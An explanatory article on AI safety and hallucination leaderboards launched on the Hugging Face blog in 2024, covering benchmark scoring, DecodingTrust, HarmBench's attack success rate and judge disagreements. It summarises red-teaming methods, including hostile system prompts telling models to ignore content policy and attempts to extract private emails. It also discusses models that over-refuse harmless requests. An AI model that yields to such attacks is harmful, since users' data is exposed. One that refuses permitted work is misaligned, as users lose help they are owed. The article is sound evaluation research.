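# Safety and trustworthiness leaderboards launched by partners on the Hugging Face blog in 2024

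## Hugging Face and its leaderboards up to January 2024

Hugging Face is a company that runs the Hub, a website where people share machine-learning models, datasets and small web applications. Between January and March 2024, university groups and startups used the company's blog to launch public rankings of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by how safely they behave. These rankings included the LLM Safety Leaderboard, the Hallucinations Leaderboard, the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard and the Chatbot Guardrails Arena. Two rankings from 2023, the Open LLM Leaderboard and Chatbot Arena, had already shown how such rankings could work, and Hugging Face had packaged much of the software for others to copy.

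### The Hub and its blog

In August 2024 the Hub held 818,208 models, according to Bertelsmann's *Hugging Face 101*, and about 55,000 web applications, which Hugging Face calls Spaces. By 2026 Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* put both figures in the millions. A Space is a program that the Hub stores and runs, with a web page as its interface. A leaderboard on the Hub is a Space whose page shows a table.

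Hugging Face keeps its blog as a folder of text files in a public code repository. A writer adds a file, lists the authors by their Hub account names and opens a pull request, which is a request for the repository's owners to merge the file. According to Hugging Face's instructions, the article goes live automatically once it is merged. A post written wholly or partly by people outside the company is a guest post. In a Hugging Face file list, partners' posts such as "leaderboard-hallucinations" and "arena-lighthouz" appear in the same folder as the company's own news about pricing and fundraising.

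Writers publish community articles from their own accounts, without Hugging Face having to merge them, so these articles did not imply the company's acceptance, as guest posts to some extent did. In 2024 community articles were still in a trial phase, open to people who joined the group described in Hugging Face's *Blog Explorers*. Hugging Face asked the group for long technical pieces and told writers to avoid advertising paid products. Organizations could not publish community articles under their own names until January 2025, and then only with a paid subscription, according to Hugging Face's *Yay! Organizations can now publish blog Articles* (2025).

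### Fixed tests and votes

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In her slides *Panorama of LM evaluations* (2025), Clémentine Fourrier, who leads evaluation at Hugging Face, describes the procedure as taking an input from the dataset, having the model generate a prediction, and scoring the prediction with a metric such as accuracy.

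Two teams can run the same benchmark on the same model and get very different scores. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), from CRFM, a Stanford research center on AI models, criticized model makers, including Google, for reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts. Fourrier's team varied only the layout of the prompt: whether it included the word "question", whether it listed the choices, and how it lettered them. She said in *Benchmarks 201*, a mid-2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, that scores moved by as much as 30 points out of 100.

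A leaderboard can remove that source of confusion if one party runs the same tests in the same way on everyone's models and publishes the scores in a ranked table. But *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,045 leaderboards and found that about 62% included scores that someone else had measured, though most of these leaderboards were on a single site, Papers With Code.

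Hugging Face itself ran the tests for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which began as an internal research project. Two of its researchers, Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall, could not reproduce published results that they wanted to compare with their own, so they posted a small table of models they had tested by hand. It was immediately popular outside the company. After about six weeks, the company asked Fourrier and the engineer Nathan Habib to turn it into a proper service. Fourrier told Latent Space that by mid-2024 the leaderboard had evaluated some 7,400 models, most of them submitted by users, and had drawn several million visitors. Startups sent messages of thanks, saying that a high rank had won them a funding round.

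Hugging Face ran every test itself, but some scores were still disputed. In 2023 users noticed that LLaMA, the Meta model then at the top of the leaderboard, had a much lower MMLU score there than in its own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigated the discrepancy. That November, Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* reported "concerning things" in the scoring of DROP, another of the tests. Fourrier later described one fault, in which the software treated a full stop as the end of the answer, so it cut decimal numbers short and marked them wrong. The team removed DROP from the leaderboard.

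The leaderboard also excluded closed models, such as GPT-4, which the public can use only through a company's servers. Hugging Face's *FAQ* for the leaderboard explained that the owner can change such a model at any time without telling anyone, and that Hugging Face could not run it on its own machines under the same conditions as the other models. The partner leaderboards of early 2024 did include closed models. Users submitted open models, while Hugging Face generally chose the closed ones, according to *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

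Chatbot Arena has no answer key, because a request such as help with an email has no correct answer to score against. LMSYS, a student group at Berkeley, opened it in spring 2023 after training a chatbot called Vicuna and finding no good way to show whether Vicuna was better than its rivals. Wei-Lin Chiang, one of the project's leads, explained in Latent Space's *In the Arena* that people find it hard to give a single reply an absolute grade and much easier to say which of two they prefer.

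*Chatbot Cage Match* (July 2023) describes Chatbot Arena's battle mode, in which a visitor types a prompt and two unnamed models reply side by side. The visitor picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both, and only then learns which models they were. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) based its ranking on 42,000 of these votes.

Elo ratings, first used in chess, turn the votes into a ranking. They have no minimum or maximum, and only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of contests, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%.

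Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* uses these two rankings as its examples and reserves the word "arena" for leaderboards based on people's votes. Fixed tests give repeatable scores, but only on what they cover, and a model that saw the questions during training can score well from memory, a problem known as contamination. Voting covers the open-ended requests that people make, but Zhao and colleagues point out that votes also vary with the difficulty of the prompts and the length and formatting of the answers, so a second round of voting may give different results.

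### From submission to table

On a Hub leaderboard that runs its own tests, a user enters a model's name in a form on the Space. The Space then writes a request to a dataset, marking the model as pending. A second program, the backend, checks that dataset for pending requests and launches the tests. It updates each model's status as it goes and writes the scores to a results dataset, which the Space uses to build the table. Hugging Face's *Building a leaderboard using a template* describes this setup of two Spaces and two datasets, in which the backend is optional.

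The Open LLM Leaderboard added another dataset with the details of each run, so anyone could look up how a model had answered a particular question. It accepted only models that worked with a stable version of Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, because the staff did not want to run strangers' code on their machines. If a model disappeared from the queue, its evaluation had usually failed, and its owner could check the request file. Users could flag a model they suspected had been trained on the test questions or was an unattributed copy of another, and its owner could defend it in a public thread.

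By late 2023 Hugging Face had made a stripped-down leaderboard that others could copy instead of building their own from scratch. The results dataset on the page for Hugging Face's *Demo Leaderboard* was last changed in November 2023. A partner copies the two Spaces and two datasets into its own account, then edits one file to point to that account and another to name its tests. Once the partner fills in some placeholder scores, the leaderboard displays a table. The backend takes longer because the partner has to write its own tests into it.

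Hugging Face (2024) published a guest post on January 12 in which the company Vectara described how it set up its leaderboard. Vectara had built a model that detects hallucinations in summaries, meaning statements that the source text does not support. It released the detector on the Hub with a code repository, then realized that it had no way to accept new models for evaluation. Vectara wrote that a simple leaderboard only requires copying the template and filling in existing results. To evaluate new models, it also rewrote the backend so that each submitted model would summarize a private set of documents and the detector would score the summaries.

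The template did not include computing power. A partner could pay for a more powerful Space, although the biggest models might not fit in one. The partner could instead have the backend call models on other servers, or run the tests on its own machines and upload the scores.

Fourrier put the public price of the kind of machine her team used for evaluations at about $100 an hour. On the tests of mid-2024, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) took roughly two hours and one with 70 billion took twenty, or around $2,000 for the larger model. Hugging Face could offer this service for free because the Open LLM Leaderboard ran on idle time in its research cluster. Evaluations had the lowest priority, so any other job could displace them.

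In *Queue is currently very slow*, a user named Walmart-the-bag complained that nothing was leaving the queue, and Fourrier replied that the cluster had been full all weekend. She also said that people had found ways around the weekly limit on submissions, and that "playing the police" took time away from better things. When another user offered to donate hardware, she declined, partly because every model on the leaderboard had so far run on the same hardware in exactly the same setup.

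By 2024, many people had made leaderboards on the Hugging Face Hub. The company hosted them, but someone still had to maintain them. Zhao and colleagues counted 379 Spaces that qualified as some kind of leaderboard and had to discard 101 because they kept crashing. Of the 180 that passed all their filters, 55% had a stated way for outsiders to submit models or results.

### Fourrier and the case for reproducible tests

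At Hugging Face, partners were most likely to deal with Fourrier. She describes her job as covering both evaluation and collaborations, including helping outsiders build evaluations. She announced partners' leaderboards in short posts on the Hub, and her Hugging Face profile lists a series of launch articles from January 2024 onward, on subjects from hallucination to code. On its page, her team, OpenEvals, describes the wider effort as a way to get people building "more leaderboards in the open for more reproducible evaluation".

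Fourrier, who came to AI from geology, told Latent Space that machine learning, like geology, is an experimental science rather than pure mathematics. Her objections to arenas, made in the same interview some months after the safety leaderboards appeared, follow from this view. An experiment needs a protocol that someone else can repeat, and an arena has none. Crowds are good at estimating quantities, such as the weight of a pig, but judging what makes a good answer is a different task. Fourrier cited research by Anthropic in which people preferred answers that agreed with them, and work by Cohere and the University of Edinburgh in which they preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. As far as she could gather, the voters were mostly American men. She thought an arena made "a very good sociological experiment" but a poor measure of whether a model gets its facts right.

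She made an exception for tests with a clear outcome, which she said a crowd can do well. Her example was red teaming, which uses inputs designed to make a model misbehave. The Chatbot Guardrails Arena, where visitors tried to extract private information from models, was suited to a crowd in at least this respect, since whether a model gave the information away is close to a yes-or-no question.

Chatbot Arena's makers accept much of the criticism. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who leads the project with Chiang, told Latent Space that it represents "the people that come and vote" and no one else. He addresses bias statistically. The Arena's later scores come from a logistic regression that predicts each vote from which two models were competing, and each model's coefficient is its score. Adding the difference in length between the two answers as a predictor separates the effect of length from the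 models' scores, which should make those scores less distorted. Angelopoulos noted that this works only under conditions that cannot always be checked. It also doesn't address Fourrier's point about repeatability, because no one can bring back the same voters with the same questions.

Fourrier was more critical of using one language model to grade another. Such judges tend to favor output from their own model family, prefer whichever answer comes first and reward wordiness. They are also bad at scoring answers on a numerical scale. Using a closed model like GPT-4 adds another problem, because no one can reproduce its grades later. She advised people who had no alternative to use a small open model built for judging and to ask it only which answer was better. Model judges are attractive because human experts are expensive. LMSYS itself used GPT-4 to grade a companion benchmark, and Chiang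 defended automatic grading by arguing that developers need a quick signal while they are still building a model.

### What each side got out of it

The most concrete benefit for partners was the software. Vectara credited the template with managing requests for new evaluations and updating the table as results came in, which it called a common need of any leaderboard. The Hub also ran the Space and helped people find it. Hugging Face kept a collection of leaderboards, invited anyone it had missed to get in touch, and offered a search tool, the Leaderboard Finder, for Spaces with the right labels.

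Hugging Face got leaderboards that its own small team had no time to make. In *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard?*, a user, TNTOutburst, asked what had become of various ideas for improving the Open LLM Leaderboard. The company answered that several of them, such as private tests and tests with regularly refreshed questions, were really proposals for new leaderboards, and pointed to some that it had created with partners. It added that its staff were "stretched quite thin". Fourrier said the Open LLM Leaderboard had no real commercial side and called it "a gift to the community". The company did get public credit for its partners' work. *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More* reported that Hugging Face had "introduced four leaderboards", and named the groups that built the tests only further down.

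## January 2024: leaderboards for trustworthiness and hallucination

*New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More* covered four leaderboards, three of them related to safety. The LLM Safety Leaderboard tested models for toxic language, bias, leaks of private data and several other faults. The Hallucinations Leaderboard tested whether models kept to the facts, or to a text they had been given. The Enterprise Scenarios Leaderboard included two safety measures alongside tests of workplace tasks. The fourth, NPHardEval, tested reasoning.

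### DecodingTrust and the LLM Safety Leaderboard

The LLM Safety Leaderboard came from the Secure Learning Lab, led by Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. It used DecodingTrust, a benchmark that Li had made in 2023 with researchers at the University of Illinois, Stanford, Berkeley, Microsoft and elsewhere. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote in *DecodingTrust* that people were already proposing GPT models for healthcare and finance, where mistakes can do serious harm, although little research existed on how trustworthy the models were. The paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

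In AIhub's *Interview with Bo Li* (2024), published that January, Li gave much the same reason. She wanted people to understand the risks of language models before deploying them widely, and noted that governments in the US and Europe had begun to ask for this. She described the leaderboard as part of a larger platform that also published examples of failures and that others could install on their own cloud servers.

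DecodingTrust scores each model out of 100 on eight "perspectives" on trustworthiness, and higher is better. The table shows the scores Wang and colleagues published for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and for Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta. The last row gives each model's average score, which is not in the paper.

| Perspective | What it tests | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
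| Toxicity | Abusive language in the output | 80.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Stereotype bias | Agreement with stereotypes about groups of people | 97.6 | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy on text altered to mislead the model | 51.0 | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Handling of unusual styles and very recent events | 75.7 | 73.6 | 87.6 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Accuracy after misleading examples in the prompt | 55.5 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
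| Privacy | Leaks of personal information | 97.4 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Machine ethics | Recognition of immoral actions | 40.6 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| Fairness | Equal predictions across demographic groups | 100.0 | 77.6 | 63.7 |
| Plain average | | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 |

In the toxicity test, a model continues each unfinished text 25 times. The standard part has about 2,400 texts, half of them harmless and half known to provoke toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automated detector of abusive language, grades the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1, and only the highest of the 25 grades counts. The test then runs again with a hostile system prompt (a standing instruction that the model gets before the user's message), which tells the model to ignore OpenAI's content policy and be rude. The final score is one minus the average of the highest grades, over both system prompts and some extra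 texts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote to be especially provocative.

With the ordinary system prompt, GPT-4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 0.3% of the harmless texts, and GPT-3.5 for 1.2%. With the hostile prompt, the rates rose to 100% for GPT-4 and 99% for GPT-3.5.

Three tests make up the privacy score. The first checks whether a model reveals email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's emails that the models had very likely seen in training. Supplying the domain, the part of an address after the @, made extraction up to 100 times more successful. The second checks whether the model reveals personal details, such as a Social Security number, that it was given earlier in the conversation. The third checks whether the model passes on news, such as a divorce, that someone has shared privately. Results on this third test depended heavily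 on wording. For example, the models could leak a secret shared "confidentially" but keep one shared "in confidence".

Wang and colleagues describe the privacy score as a weighted average, with a weight of 0.4 for the Enron test and 0.3 for each of the other two, but the published scores for all models match equal weights. GPT-4, for example, scored 77.27, 72.89 and 48.18 on the three tests. Its published privacy score is 66.11, the simple average, whereas the stated weights would give 67.23. The difference is small, but it would matter to anyone trying to reproduce the ranking.

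GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5 on six of the eight perspectives, although it was usually the better model on standard tests. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. With an ordinary system prompt, both models agreed with about 1% of the stereotypes in the bias test. When instructed in the system prompt to be biased, GPT-4 agreed with 60% and GPT-3.5 with 36%. In the ethics test, GPT-4 was slightly better at judging short scenarios, but it accepted 54.5% of immoral actions when given prompts designed to mislead it, compared with 19.9% for GPT-3.5. Li told AIhub that GPT-4's greater vulnerability was surprising, and concerning because so many people used it.

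These results apply to two versions of the models from March 2023. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language models, credits DecodingTrust with one of the first broad evaluations of closed models but treats such benchmarks as snapshots. A leaderboard can keep adding new models, but testing them costs money. Wang and colleagues report that the full set of tests cost about $520 in fees for GPT-3.5 and $9,000 for GPT-4, and that the misleading examples accounted for nearly half of the GPT-4 cost.

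### Ranking by an average

There is little documentation outside the launch announcement of how the leaderboard turned eight scores into one rank. Wang and colleagues gave no overall score. *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More* describes the method only as similar to that of the Enterprise Scenarios Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score.

Patronus AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, built the Enterprise Scenarios Leaderboard. According to *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More*, it tested how accurately models answered questions about finance, law, customer support and creative writing, and how likely they were to return toxic answers or leak confidential information. Each test gave a score from 1 to 100, and the model with the highest average came first. A model that leaked confidential information could therefore still rank high if it scored well on other tests, such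 as law, but visitors could avoid this by sorting the table by a single test.

The same thing can happen when every test is about safety. If one model scores 90 and 50 on two tests and another scores 70 on both, they both average 70, although the first fails half of one test. Measured by distance from a perfect (100, 100), the second model does better, at 42.4 points away compared with 51.0 for the first.

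*Libra-Leaderboard* (Haonan Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance of this kind for a later ranking that combines safety with capability. The formula is 1 − √(((1−x)² + (1−y)²)/2), where x is the safety score and y the capability score, each between 0 and 1. The uneven model scores 63.9 out of 100 and the even one 70.0.

Llama 2 has the highest average of the three models in the table, but extending the distance formula to all eight perspectives would put GPT-3.5 first with 69.4, ahead of Llama 2 with 66.6 and GPT-4 with 66.5. Llama 2 would lose its lead because its machine-ethics score is so low.

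Llama 2's lead on the average also depends on a questionable fairness score. The fairness test measures the gap between demographic groups in how often a model predicts a favorable outcome, such as a high income. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone has no gap and scores 100, even if its predictions are useless. Llama 2 and three other small open models scored exactly 100, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high fairness score goes with weaker predictions. Without the fairness score, GPT-3.5 averages 71.7 and Llama 2 averages 71.1.

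Libra-Leaderboard's safety score is also a plain average, taken over 57 datasets. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best safety score, 90 out of 100, but scored only 25 on resisting attempts to extract its prompt. Someone choosing a model to handle private data would learn more from the privacy results than from any overall rank.

### The Hallucinations Leaderboard

Pasquale Minervini of the University of Edinburgh and Fourrier of Hugging Face created the first version of the Hallucinations Leaderboard. Most of the others who built it were also at Edinburgh, with a few at University College London, Peking University and the company Together AI. In their guest post on the Hugging Face blog, *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, the team wrote that new open models were appearing constantly and that the leaderboard should help researchers and engineers find the reliable ones. The team used Hugging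 Face's template but ran the tests mainly on Edinburgh's own computers.

The builders divided hallucinations into two kinds. A factuality hallucination contradicts the real world, as when a model names Charles Lindbergh as the first person on the moon. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or from a text given to the model. In their example, a summary of a news article changes the date of an event from October 2023 to October 2006.

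A model can be good at recalling facts and bad at following a passage it is given, or the reverse. NQ-Swap, a test on the leaderboard, takes a passage that answers a question and replaces the answer with another name of the same type. The model passes if it gives the name in the passage, even though that name is false, and fails if it gives the correct answer from memory.

The tests came from existing research and fell into seven groups:

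- **Closed-book questions:** The model answers from memory. NQ Open uses questions that people typed into Google, TriviaQA uses quiz questions, and TruthfulQA tests truthfulness.
- **Fact-checking:** The model decides whether a claim is true, as in FEVER.
- **Summarization:** The model summarizes news articles from the BBC, CNN and the Daily Mail.
- **Reading comprehension:** The model answers questions about a passage. In SQuAD 2.0, some of the questions have no answer in the passage.
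- **Instruction following:** IFEval sets several conditions at once, such as a minimum length and no commas. MemoTrap asks for an unexpected ending to a familiar saying.
- **Hallucination detection:** The model judges whether a statement is true or whether someone else's answer contains a hallucination.
- **Self-consistency:** The model writes about the same subject several times, and another model checks whether the versions agree.

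The leaderboard ran these tests with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, open-source software from the research group EleutherAI. The model gets no extra training for the test, but the prompt often includes a few solved examples before the question. Researchers call each example a "shot", so a prompt with eight examples is an 8-shot prompt.

### Misleading high scores

The builders disclosed several early results that had little to do with reliability. In the self-consistency test, each model wrote six Wikipedia-style passages from the same opening words, and a second model checked whether the other five supported the first. Mistral 7B OpenOrca scored highest, partly because, the builders found, it always returned an empty answer, which made its six answers fully consistent. Another model did well because its six passages were nearly identical.

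On MemoTrap, one of the best models was BLOOM 560M, which is less than a twentieth the size of LLaMA2 13B. A typical prompt is to write a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models tend to have memorized the usual ending, "fonder", and give that instead. A small model that never learned the saying has an advantage, so a high score may reflect ignorance of common sayings as much as skill at following instructions.

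The leading model on NQ Open changed with the number of examples in the prompt. With 8 examples, Falcon 7B was ahead, and LLaMA2 13B often answered with a single token (a word or part of a word). This may have been partly because the software cut off every answer at the first comma, full stop or line break. With 64 examples, the problem largely disappeared and LLaMA2 13B took the lead, matching the reference answer 34% of the time. The Open LLM Leaderboard had removed the DROP benchmark because of a similar fault with full stops.

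In summarization, GPT-JT 6B was among the best models on ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. It scored well largely by copying the first sentences of the article. ROUGE is a weak test of faithfulness because an error of one word, such as the wrong year in the builders' example of a hallucinated news summary, would barely lower the score. The guest post also listed two measures better suited to testing faithfulness, but the later paper used only a version of ROUGE for its summarization results.

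The builders found these problems by reading the models' answers and could not have seen them from the ranking alone. They published a sample of the answers so that others could read them too.

### Results of the later paper

That April, *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 20 models on 15 tasks and averaged the results into two scores, one for factuality and one for faithfulness. After instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, Mistral 7B's faithfulness score rose from 38.6 to 43.3 and its factuality score fell from 55.4 to 50.7.

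Hong and colleagues take the results as a sign that training a model to follow instructions may make it less accurate. Their figures support this only weakly. Of the seven tuned models, five became more faithful and four became more factual. Both Llama 2 chat models improved on both scores, and Vicuna, also built on Llama 2, gained 11.3 points in factuality but lost 0.8 in faithfulness. The effect seems to depend on how the developers tuned the model.

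Model size had a steadier effect. In every family the paper compared, larger models scored higher on both measures and usually gained more in factuality. From the smallest to the largest BLOOM model, factuality rose by 5.6 points and faithfulness by 4.1. Hong and colleagues suggest that larger models store more knowledge and so depend less on the text they are given. They also found that models were better at judging whether a statement was true or faithful than at producing true or faithful ones.

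### Scores that reward guessing

NQ Open and TriviaQA give an answer one point if it exactly matches the reference answer and zero otherwise, so "I don't know" scores the same as a false statement. If model A answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, while model B gets 45 right and declines the other 55, A ranks first on accuracy, 50% to 45%, even though B never states a falsehood. This is a serious flaw in a hallucination leaderboard. SQuAD 2.0 rewards a model for recognizing that a passage has no answer, but it was one test among many.

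In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed a test around this problem for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test had 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. The main score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, so a wrong answer cancels a right one and declining to answer doesn't change the score. Model A would score 0 and model B would score 45.

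The test also has a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. The rate is 100% for A, which guessed every time it did not know, and 0% for B. A rate of 60% therefore does not mean that 60% of a model's answers are false.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall, with a score of 4.8, because it guessed less often and was almost as accurate, at 36%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their formula, which is that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth, though no real model came close to doing so.

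By late 2026 the company had reduced the test to 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test now counts toward the company's overall index as two separate components, with accuracy given twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations. B would still beat A under this rule.

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but has a hallucination rate of 59%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on AA-Omniscience in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, with a hallucination rate of 11%. That was up from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released to paying users two weeks earlier, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？*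 (2026).

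## February and March 2024: leaderboards for adversarial prompts and data leaks

On February 23, 2024, the startup Haize Labs launched the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard, which ranked models by how well they resisted prompts meant to make them misbehave. On March 21, the startup Lighthouz AI opened the Chatbot Guardrails Arena, where members of the public tried to get bank customers' details out of chatbots. The January leaderboards had included some tests of this kind among many others, but these two based their entire rankings on them.

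### The Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard

Haize Labs sells software for testing AI systems and monitoring them in use. AI Engineer's *Haize Labs* says Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li founded the company in 2023. Dina (2026) writes in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that Tang, the chief executive, started it in 2024. Either way, the company was very young when it launched the leaderboard.

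The leaderboard has little documentation outside the launch announcement. Its Space on the Hub, Haize Labs' *red-teaming-resistance-benchmark*, contains a web page of only 344 bytes, apparently just enough to embed a site hosted elsewhere, so the Space itself holds no scores or explanation of the method. In April 2024, the user zhiminy asked in *What is the name of this leaderboard?* what it was called, having failed to find a name on its main page.

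*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), a paper testing models that can look up information before answering, gives some idea of the prompts. The researchers took 919 of their prompts from the "Redteaming Resistance Benchmark", which they credit to Li and Tang, so this is very likely the Haize Labs collection. They describe it as containing various benchmarks and class its prompts as plain harmful requests, unlike another set, whose writers had disguised the requests.

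Without search, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 16% of the plain requests and 82% of the disguised ones. A model that did well on plain requests could still give harmful answers when an attacker disguised the request.

### Attack success rate

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark published the same month, documents in full how such a ranking can work. It tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. Bo Li, who led DecodingTrust, co-wrote it.

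HarmBench starts from a list of 510 harmful behaviors, such as writing a certain kind of malware. An attack method turns each behavior into a set of prompts, and the model under test answers them. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, then compares each answer with the behavior and returns 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these results:

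ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(answer, behavior)

Here N is the number of prompts and c is the classifier's verdict. A lower rate is better. If 30 of 200 prompts succeed, the rate is 15%.

For most behaviors, the classifier was a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues had trained for the job. It counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the prompt asked, even if, for example, the malware it wrote would not run, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. For copyrighted text, HarmBench used a stricter test that checks whether the model reproduced the actual words. The largest models did worse on this test, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller ones were unable to recite the text.

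The answer length that researchers allowed could change the rate by up to 30% with the simple word-matching judges used in earlier papers. HarmBench therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens for every model.

Mazeika and colleagues ranked models by their average attack success rate (ASR) across attacks. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked on all the models. Robustness did not vary consistently with size within a model family, but it differed widely between families, which suggests that training matters more than size.

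The choice of attacks also affects how models rank. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to resist one strong attack, which then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. But Llama 2 7B Chat was more robust when results were averaged over all the attacks. The average also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose whichever method works best.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

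HarmBench's classifier is one of many ways to judge whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, most of which reported an attack success rate. Classifiers judged the answers in 39 papers, general language models in 35 and people in 13, while 14 papers searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. Some papers combined these methods. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

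To test how much the results depend on the judge, Wan and colleagues ran the same attack on two Meta models, with 520 harmful requests for each, and had eight automated judges assess the answers. One author also labeled every answer by hand. The table shows the hand labels and the two judges whose results differed most on which model was safer.

| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 7B Chat | ASR, Llama 3 8B Instruct |
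|---|---|---|
| Human author | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 looks safer than Llama 2 when the HarmBench classifier is the judge, but less safe when the judge is OpenAI Moderation, a filter for harmful text. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human author had judged acceptable, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The filter checks only the answer, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

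Other disagreements are about what counts as harmful. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story in which pirates demand a victim's underwear. OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as a parody. One judge graded answers from 1 to 5. Counting grades of 3 and above as harmful gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

The hand labels are one person's opinion, and Wan and colleagues do not treat them as the truth. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, the gap between the two models was statistically significant under OpenAI Moderation but not under the HarmBench classifier. When Wan and colleagues compared two attacks of very different strength, all eight judges agreed on which was stronger. The choice of judge may explain a difference of a few points on a leaderboard, but probably not one of 50 points.

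### The model that refuses everything

A ranking based only on harmful answers has a more basic flaw, whoever the judge is, because it ignores whether the answers are useful. Scale Labs, for example, ranks models by the number of violations in their answers to 1,000 adversarial prompts, from fewest to most. A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would have no violations and take first place, and so would a model too broken to write anything relevant. DecodingTrust's fairness test had a similar loophole.

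This can affect real models too. Zhan and colleagues trained one version of Qwen 2.5 7B with a safety reward only for harmless final answers, and another with added rewards for helpful answers and safe searches. On the disguised requests, the first gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time and the second 1.9%, so the first would rank higher on attack success. But its safe answers averaged 1.38 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.16 for the second. Zhan and colleagues explain that rewarding safe answers alone encourages flat refusals.

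The remedy is to add harmless requests to the test and count how many the model refuses. Researchers call such refusals over-refusal. The most useful requests to add are ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) measures both kinds of error in guardrail models, which are filters that label messages safe or unsafe. It was produced in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the filters tested, although Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

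The benchmark reports recall, the share of unsafe messages that a filter catches, and specificity, the share of safe messages that it lets through. A filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100% and a specificity of 0%. The main score, F1, combines the filter's correct blocks with both kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2 × correct blocks / (2 × correct blocks + wrong blocks + misses)

One of the three datasets, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain alarming words. A filter that catches 180 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly blocks 25 of the safe ones has an F1 of 360/405, or 89%. A filter that blocks all 450 gets 400/650, or 62%, even though it doesn't distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. On ToxicChat, where only about 7% of the prompts are toxic, blocking everything would score about 13%. F1 therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and recall and specificity are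 easier to interpret on their own.

Artificial Analysis doesn't recommend a single balance between catching harmful content and letting harmless content through. A child-safety tool may need to catch as much as possible, while needless blocks will annoy users of a creative-writing app. The benchmark covers filters rather than chatbots, but a chatbot leaderboard could likewise have one column for harmful requests answered and another for harmless requests refused.

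### A round in the Chatbot Guardrails Arena

Lighthouz AI offered to stress-test other companies' AI applications. The computer scientist Srijan Kumar was the contact for that work and for collaborations on the arena. In the arena, "guardrail" means a filter or set of instructions placed around a model to block unwanted input or output.

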